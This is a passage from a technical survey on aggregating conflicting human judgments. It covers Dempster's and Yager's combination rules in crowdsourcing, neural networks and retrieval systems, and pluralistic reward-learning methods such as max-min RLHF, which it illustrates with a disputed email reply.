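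Thierry and colleagues describe two earlier systems that also beat majority voting. CASCAD discounts answers according to a test of expertise and combines them by Dempster's rule, though its designers tested it on generated data. CGS-BLA combines discounted answers by Lefèvre and Elouedi's rule, which keeps some belief mass on the empty set as a warning of conflict. CGS-BLA then converts the result to probabilities to choose an answer, which removes the warning.

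Measures of expertise can also reflect something other than skill. Dubois, Gros and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the expertise of workers for crowdsourcing applications*, asked listeners to rate the sound quality of music. Five recordings contained known amounts of added noise, and the researchers measured each listener's expertise by how closely her ranking of those five matched the expected order. According to Thierry and colleagues, listeners in the United States scored higher on this measure than listeners in Asia, and Dubois and colleagues attributed the gap to cultural differences. A developer who gave less weight to annotators with low scores would reduce one culture's influence while believing she was removing errors.

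### Dempster's rule inside a neural network

Neural networks learn by following gradients, which describe how much the output changes when a parameter changes slightly. A combination rule inside a network must therefore have manageable derivatives as well as give sensible results. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Antonin Sulc, October 2026) compares Dempster's rule by this standard with Yager's, which moves the conflict to the frame, the set of all possible answers.

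Dempster's result for a set $S$ is the unscaled product $m_\cap(S)$ divided by $1-\kappa$. Both the product and κ depend on the first source's mass on a set $X$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial m_\oplus(S)}{\partial m_1(X)}=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\,\frac{\partial m_\cap(S)}{\partial m_1(X)}+\frac{m_\cap(S)}{(1-\kappa)^2}\,\frac{\partial \kappa}{\partial m_1(X)}$$

As the sources approach total conflict, $1-\kappa$ approaches zero and the gradient can grow without limit. The second term has $(1-\kappa)^2$ in its denominator, but it never exceeds $1/(1-\kappa)$ because $m_\cap(S)$ cannot exceed $1-\kappa$. In Sulc's example, two sources put the same mass on different answers and the rest on the frame. The largest derivative is then exactly $1/(1-\kappa)$, which is 1.33 when κ is 0.25 and about 5,000 when κ is 0.9998.

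Zadeh's example is fragile for the same reason. Its $1-\kappa$ is 0.0001, so the combined mass on concussion initially rises 9,900 times as fast as the first doctor's mass on it. Moving 0.0001 of his mass was therefore enough to overturn the certain diagnosis of a tumour.

Yager's rule involves no division. With one source fixed, the result is a weighted sum of the other source's masses, and the weights are never greater than 1. Sulc proves that no derivative can exceed 1, however severe the conflict. On 200 random pairs of mass functions with an average κ of 0.75, gradients were about seven times as large under Dempster's rule as under Yager's.

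This guarantee covers only the combination step, so Yager's rule does not remove every large gradient from training. The network's loss includes the negative logarithm of the belief in the correct class, which has a steep slope when that belief is small. Suppose two sources put 0.99 on different classes and one of them is right. Under Yager's rule, the belief in the correct class is about 0.01, and the loss has a slope of about 100 with respect to the mistaken source's mass on that class. The slope is the same under Dempster's rule, because its larger derivative is divided by a larger belief.

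Sulc tested both rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image network fed three "heads", small output layers that each produced a mass function over the ten classes and the frame. The network combined the three mass functions and was trained on one correct label per photograph, without data on how people had voted. Sulc then compared the final mass on the frame with the votes in CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test photographs.

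| | Yager | Dempster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the photographs | 94.33% | 94.26% |
| Rank correlation of frame mass with human disagreement | 0.278 | 0.263 |
| Average frame mass on the most contested tenth | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Detection of unfamiliar images (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.860 | 0.912 |

Both rules ranked contested photographs about equally well; the difference between their correlations was within the margin of error. But on the photographs that divided people most, Yager's frame mass was nine times as large as Dempster's. Sulc argues that Yager's frame mass can therefore be read as an amount of ignorance without further adjustment. However, training penalises mass on the frame, and the strength of the penalty sets the overall level, which weakens the claim. A value of 0.044, for example, does not mean that 4.4% of people disagreed. A developer who prefers Dempster's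 rule could also save κ before rescaling.

Accuracy was nearly identical under the two rules, so Dempster's gradients did little harm here. Sulc stopped $1-\kappa$ from falling below a tiny minimum and capped the size of every update for both rules. The three heads also rarely disagreed, with an average conflict of only 0.022 on the test photographs. Training on real annotators who contradict each other would be a harder test.

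The heads also cannot stand in for people, because they read the same features and learn from the same labels. Conflict between them shows that a photograph is ambiguous to one network. The network could learn to discount an unreliable head, but it still kept more than 99.99% of one head's mass when Sulc fed that head corrupted features.

The results on human disagreement come from a single training run. In a similar test on language, 100 people judged how the sentences in each of 1,514 pairs were logically related. The frame mass had a correlation of 0.346 with their disagreement, but the entropy of an ordinary classifier's probabilities had a slightly higher correlation, 0.390.

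### Retrieved sources, debating models and rankings

Language models often look up documents before they answer, and the documents may contradict each other. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a small model to turn each of five retrieved passages into a mass function over the candidate answers. For an irrelevant passage, nearly all the mass goes on the frame. The system then combines the mass functions and checks the final mass on the frame. It answers directly if that mass is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer if it is above 0.65.

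Their rule moves a fraction λ of the conflict to the frame and divides the rest of the available mass among the answers in proportion to each answer's unscaled support. With λ = 1, this is Yager's rule. They compared several settings with Dempster's rule on questions whose retrieved passages were ambiguous or contradictory.

| Rule | Responses with an unsupported claim | Conflicts acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
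| Dempster | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| λ = 0 | 42.1% | 38.4% |
| λ = 0.3 | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| λ = 0.6 | 34.8% | 51.2% |
| λ = 1 (Yager) | 35.2% | 49.8% |

Keeping the conflict, which Dempster's rule discards, improved the results substantially. With Dempster's rule, the system did no better than the strongest existing method tested, which made unsupported claims in 45.3% of its responses. Part of the improvement comes from giving fewer definite answers. At λ = 0.6, the system avoided a definite answer 39% of the time, compared with 25% for the existing method.

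The λ = 0 row is hard to explain. The frame receives even less mass there than under Dempster's rule, which scales up the frame's mass along with everything else. Less mass on the frame should have led the system to acknowledge fewer conflicts, but it acknowledged more, so something else must also have affected its responses.

Other systems use Dempster's rule and discard the conflict. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to language models that debate a question over several rounds. Each model's masses represent how similar its reasoning is to each other model's, and the combined masses help set how random its next answer will be. Replacing Dempster's rule with averaging lowered accuracy. This is weak evidence about severe conflict, because with three models the paper's formula always leaves at least 0.6 of each model's mass on the frame. The conflict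 between any two models therefore cannot exceed 0.16, so rescaling changes little.

*LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (2025) asks a model the same questions several times and offers Dempster's rule as one of three ways to combine the answers. Repeated answers from one model share its training and mistakes, so they don't meet the rule's assumption of independence.

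*EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each position is when a language model ranks products for a user. It combines three signals from a single run of the model: how clearly the model separates neighbouring items, how concentrated its attention is, and how its output probabilities change down the list. The method discounts each signal by its uncertainty and then divides out the conflict, as Dempster's rule does. However, the formula as printed does not always return a valid mass function. If two signals each put 0.5 on the same position and 0.5 on the frame, the combined masses add up to 0.875 instead of 1.

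For AI judges, Wu and colleagues mention that the theory has also served to merge several models' evaluations of attempts to bypass safety rules.

### What a test on a reward model would need

A search of research preprints found no reward model that learns from human preferences through one of these rules, though a single search could have missed one. The closest match was *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), which trains several reward models and gives the more confident ones more weight. Each model represents an input as a probability distribution. If that distribution is close to a fixed default, the model has learned little about the input and receives a low weight, much as an uninformative source has little influence in the theory of evidence. But if two confident models contradict each other, the weighted average hides the contradiction.

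A fair comparison should use ordinary reward learning on every vote as its baseline, because a model trained on majority labels would be too easy to beat. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that ordinary reward learning fits scores to the average of the annotators' preference probabilities.

All the models should use the same network, the same annotators and the same number of judgments. Annotators should be able to state their certainty and select more than one response, as in the bird campaigns. Every model should receive this extra information, because if only the evidence-theory model did, any improvement might come from the information and not from the rule. The test should also include a model that averages the masses and separately predicts the average distance between annotators, to check whether more elaborate rules perform any better.

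It is better to judge the models by how closely their predicted vote shares on new pairs match those of a fresh panel than by how often they pick the majority's favourite, which would reveal little about false consensus. The panel has to be fairly large, since a few annotators can easily agree by chance. The models should also distinguish pairs that divide people from pairs that people find equally good and pairs that nobody can judge. These three kinds of pair need separate scores because reward models can confuse them, as those in *Diverging Preferences* did.

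Repeating the training with 5, 20 and 100 annotators per pair would show whether the measure of conflict depends on how the annotators split or only on how many there are. Finally, the researchers should train a policy on each reward with the same penalty and count how often it produces a response like C, which few people want. A reward model that predicts disagreement perfectly could still fail this test, because reinforcement learning uses only a single score.

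## Keeping several reward functions and choosing a policy from them

A developer can postpone combining preferences into a single score by learning several reward functions, each representing a different set of preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such alternatives make the rule for combining people's preferences more explicit. The system must still send one reply, so the developer needs a way to choose it.

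### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn one reward function $r_u$ for each group $u$ and train a single policy for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

The method requires a record of which annotator made each judgment, but not which group each annotator belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts all her choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy in steps, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and improving the policy for that group.

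Chakraborty and colleagues motivate this with an impossibility theorem. A single reward model learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences, so a policy trained on it falls short of a given group's best policy. They prove a lower bound on this shortfall, and the bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the annotators falls. But if two groups have different best policies, any single policy falls short for at least one of them. Max–min training also produces a single policy, so it can shift the shortfall between groups but cannot eliminate it.

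In the main experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was ten times as large, that figure fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The grouping algorithm recovered the correct groups after four rounds.

The max–min policy's responses beat the starting model's 56% to 60% of the time by the smaller group's standards, across three pairs of groups. A policy trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one data won 45% to 46% of the time. However, the max–min policy's reward models were trained on equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with a policy whose single reward was also trained on equal groups, which won 52% to 54% of the time. The test used only 50 prompts.

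The objective contains no group sizes, so a tiny group can gain a veto. Suppose 99 annotators and one dissenter have these rewards, and ignore the penalty:

| | Firm email | Conciliatory email | Response C | Max–min choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 annotators | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Dissenter | −3 | −2.9 | −2 | Response C |
| Dissenter, with 5 added to every score | 2 | 2.1 | 3 | Firm email |

The dissenter is worse off than the others whatever the policy writes, so the policy writes C, which changes the subject. Compared with the firm email, the 99 each lose 3 points and the dissenter gains 1. Adding 5 to all the dissenter's scores would stop the dissenter from overriding the other 99. Since reward scores have no natural zero, who counts as worst off depends on how the developer normalises them.

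The max–min objective also doesn't prevent the false consensus in Zadeh's example. With perfect optimisation, the max–min policy is a geometric pool of the groups' policies, weighted towards the groups that are hardest to satisfy. The two groups in the email example are mirror images, so their weights are equal. If each group's own policy would write the other's favourite once in a million times, the max–min policy writes C 83% of the time, the same as a policy optimised for averaged rewards. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max–min as the extreme case of a family of aggregation rules, so developers could choose a less extreme one.

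A small group can also be served badly because its reward model has too little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the max–min method came close to treating the groups equally only once the minority reached about 20%. Their remedy keeps the max–min objective but has all groups share a layer of the reward model, so the majority's data helps the model learn traits that the minority also values. Only the weights on those traits differ between groups.

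They tested this with simulated groups. In the film-review task, both groups liked short texts, and the minority also wanted the texts to be positive. In the mathematics task, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared layer |
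|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing a layer helped most when the minority was very small. In mathematics, sharing did worse than separate models once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared layer was a constraint.

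Mukherjee and colleagues also state a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose own best policy is most varied. This cannot be true in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its average reward but not its best policy, as with the dissenter above. Using the lemma as a rule would also prioritize the group with the mildest preferences, since its best policy is the most varied.

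### Reward functions that reproduce the votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* needs neither group labels nor annotators' identities. It learns a small set of reward functions with weights that sum to one. If 60% of annotators prefer the firm email, the functions that score it higher should have a total weight of 0.6. The objective is to minimise the average squared error

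$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\hat p(A\succ B)-p(A\succ B)\big)^2\big]$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer A and $\hat p$ is the total weight of the functions that do. Each function can then train its own policy, so a 60–40 split doesn't have to become one nearly certain answer.

A small set is enough because it works like an opinion poll. If a developer could draw $k$ annotators at random and copy their reward functions, the expected squared error on any pair would be $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 functions, that is at most 0.01, or a typical miss of no more than ten percentage points, however large the population. But the paper proves that no fast algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

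The algorithm adds one reward model at a time. It fits the first model to the vote shares. It fits each later model to the remaining errors and then readjusts all the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single ranking of the responses could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

That benchmark is easy to beat because it treats a single reward function as predicting that one response gets every vote, so a 60–40 split gives it a squared error of at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicts 60% would have no error on that pair. The experiment shows that several rankings represent a split better than one does, but not that they predict vote shares better than ordinary reward learning. Their advantage is that each can train a policy with a consistent point of view.

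Calibration on pairs can still produce a response that nobody likes best. Suppose half the annotators have the first ranking in the top row, and half have the second:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Firm, C, conciliatory | Conciliatory, C, firm |
| Learned reward functions | C, firm, conciliatory | Conciliatory, firm, C |

Every pair splits 50–50 in both rows, so the learned functions are perfectly calibrated. But a policy trained on one of them would produce C, which is no annotator's first choice. The paper acknowledges that votes on pairs cannot reveal preferences over larger sets, and suggests collecting full rankings or asking people to pick the best of several responses.

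The set of reward functions can also omit small minorities. Leaving out a consistent 5% of annotators changes no share by more than five points, which adds at most 0.0025 to the squared error of an otherwise perfect set. The paper proposes keeping out extreme views by deleting the reward functions that disagree most with the population. This would limit the influence of someone who wants abusive replies, but the level of disagreement cannot distinguish that preference from an unusual but reasonable one.

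### Rewards for users and groups

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, if there are at least two types of user and no information about the annotators, no method can always learn from their votes which response has the highest average reward. This extends the result of Siththaranjan and colleagues to any continuous model of how people choose.

Park and colleagues use that information to give each user $i$ a personal reward:

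$$r_i(x,y)=\big\langle \psi(x,y),\,\theta_i\big\rangle$$

The vector $\psi$ describes the response by a few learned traits, which might include firmness and length, and $\theta_i$ contains the weight user $i$ gives each one. The algorithm fits the traits and everyone's weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible, then trains a policy for each user. Everyone's data helps to learn the traits, so each user only has to supply enough comparisons to estimate her own weights. If she has made too few even for that, Park and colleagues suggest grouping users with similar preferences and learning a reward for each group.

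The weakness is that a user may not have one fixed set of values. Someone who likes firm replies to colleagues may want conciliatory ones to her manager, and the model will mispredict her preference unless its traits capture the difference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* warns that personalisation can also create echo chambers.

The method in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) needs only one comparison per user, but it also needs to know which groups each user belongs to. Groups can overlap, so a user may count as both a parent and an expert. The policy gives different users different mixes of responses. The method aims to ensure that, within every group, no fixed mix wins many more comparisons against the policy than it loses.

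The algorithm keeps one mix of responses per group. When a user arrives, it blends the mixes of all her groups, shows her two responses to compare, and updates each of those mixes. The final policy averages the blends from every round. If half of users want the firm email and half the conciliatory one, any fixed mix of the two satisfies 50% of them on average, while a policy that chooses based on each user's type can satisfy everyone.

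The main experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home, plus one group containing everyone. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons for training. They then divided the average rating a group's best fixed mix would get by the policy's average rating. A ratio of 1.08 means the fixed mix would do 8% better. A parallel test used ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" from an AI model playing different people.

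| Policy | Worst group's ratio, coffees | Worst group's ratio, answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, which seeks a mix that no other beats in pairwise votes | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, choosing at random served the worst-off group better than either method that learned one mix for everyone. Those two methods raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The result is encouraging for group rewards, but neither test trained a language model, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at held-out ratings.

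Separate mixes can help only if group membership predicts preferences. For the email, the user's office is probably a better predictor than her age. The guarantee also holds only on average within each group, so a mother who disagrees with most parents may still get replies she dislikes. The error depends on how many people in a group have made comparisons, so to reach the same error for a group with 1% of users as for a group that includes everyone, the developer needs about 100 times as many people in total.

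Someone also has to choose the groups and decide how much each counts. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should set the stakeholders' weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts.

### Turning masses into a choice

A developer who has kept mass functions instead of reward functions faces the same final step. Smets kept the masses until someone had to act, and only then converted them to betting probabilities:

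$$\mathrm{BetP}(y)=\sum_{S\ni y}\frac{m(S)}{|S|\,\big(1-m(\varnothing)\big)}$$

Dividing by $1-m(\varnothing)$ removes the conflict. Suppose one annotator puts 0.9 on one email, a second puts 0.9 on the other, and both put their remaining 0.1 on the whole frame. Another two annotators cannot tell which email is better. The table shows each pair's combined masses under Smets's rule.

| | Opposed pair | Pair who cannot tell |
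|---|---|---|
| Conflict, on the empty set | 0.81 | 0 |
| Mass on each email | 0.09 | 0 |
| Mass on the whole frame | 0.01 | 1 |
| Belief in each email | 0.09 | 0 |
| Plausibility of each email | 0.10 | 1 |
| Betting probability of each email | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every line except the last distinguishes the two pairs. Choosing the email with the highest belief or plausibility would not help either, because the two emails tie in both columns. The developer has to look at the values themselves before picking the largest.

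When the evidence isn't symmetrical, the choice of rule can determine the answer. Add a third reply that is firm about the facts and conciliatory in tone, and suppose that 100 annotators judge which reply is best. Twenty are sure of the firm email and 15 of the conciliatory one. Forty rule out only the firm email, and 25 rule out only the conciliatory one. Averaging their masses gives:

| | Firm | Conciliatory | Mixed |
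|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | **0.20** | 0.15 | 0 |
| Betting probability | 0.325 | **0.35** | 0.325 |
| Plausibility | 0.45 | 0.55 | **0.65** |

Each rule picks a different email. Belief counts only definite support, so it suits decisions that need positive evidence, such as recommending a medicine. Plausibility favours the mixed email because the fewest people have ruled it out. This is useful when objections matter most, but a response that nobody has examined has a plausibility of 1 and would beat all three. Betting probabilities suit a series of many small decisions whose gains and losses average out, if an equal split is a reasonable guess about what people don't know.

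The system could also choose a set of acceptable answers. Belief, plausibility and betting probability never fall when a set gets larger, so choosing the set with the highest value would always select everything. Martin suggests penalising larger sets, though he finds the size of the penalty hard to choose. He also describes comparing the combined masses with those of a source that is certain of a given set, repeating this for each set, and choosing the closest match. His printed formula selects the furthest, presumably by mistake. By Jousselme's distance, the closest set here is {conciliatory, mixed}, at 0.415, compared with 0.425 for all three emails.

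A set avoids inventing a single winner, but the developer would still need a separate measure of conflict to tell disagreement from uncertainty.

### One disputed email, four possible replies

Suppose that, for the original request for help with an insulting email, 60% of users want a firm reply and 40% want a conciliatory one. The table shows how many would receive the reply they want.

| What the system does | Users who want firm | Users who want conciliatory | All users |
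|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the firm email | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Writes one compromise | 0% | 0% | 0%, but everyone may find it acceptable |
| Samples in proportion to support | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Offers both emails | 100% | 100% | 100%, with more to read |
| Asks which they want | 100% | 100% | 100%, after one more message |

A compromise is appropriate when the people on both sides would accept it. If a user's favourite email scores 1 and the other scores 0, the mixed email does better on average than always writing the firm one, provided users value the mixed email at more than 0.6. The mixed email is also consistent and treats the two sides alike. But the developer needs evidence that people accept it, because the same reasoning could otherwise justify response C. A compromise is a poor way to settle a question of fact.

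Sampling suits requests where variety is valuable, such as story ideas. For this email it is less useful than always following the majority, because many people who want a firm reply get the other kind. It is also inconsistent, since two users who send the same request get different emails 48% of the time. Choosing a policy once for each user would make that user's replies consistent, but 48% of users would then always get the kind they don't want. Sampling is fair to the two groups because each gets its share of the replies, but that does little for a person who needed the other email. For medical doses it would be indefensible, because some patients would get an answer known to be less well supported.

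Presenting both views works well when the user has time to read them and can choose between them. Here the system could write two short drafts and say what each is likely to achieve. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests such a range of answers for open-ended advice, but warns that even neutral-looking answers can frame a question in a biased way. For example, putting the firm draft first may lead more people to send it. If one view rests on a factual error, giving it equal space makes the answer less accurate. An AI agent that sends the email itself cannot use this option, because it can send only one reply.

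A clarifying question is best when the user has the missing information. The system would learn more about the right reply by asking "Do you need to stay on good terms with this person?" than by consulting another hundred annotators. On the same scale from 0 to 1, asking beats always writing the firm email if the extra message lowers the user's score by less than 0.4. With a 95–5 split, the reduction would have to be less than 0.05. The system therefore shouldn't ask every time annotators disagree, because disagreement is common and users would soon tire of the questions.

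Referring the user to a person is appropriate when the user cannot supply what is missing and a mistake would be serious. If the insults are part of a pattern of harassment, someone in human resources or a union may know what protection the user has and be able to act. Referral takes the most time, and it is unfair to users who have nobody to turn to. Different advisers may also give different answers.

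The stored measures can help the system choose between these replies. High ignorance is a reason to ask or refer, while strong conflict between confident people makes it more useful to offer both drafts. If the developer instead lets an ordinary reward model choose, the annotators who supply its training data must compare a finished email with a question whose answer they never see. They may well prefer the finished email, even if the question would have led to a better one.
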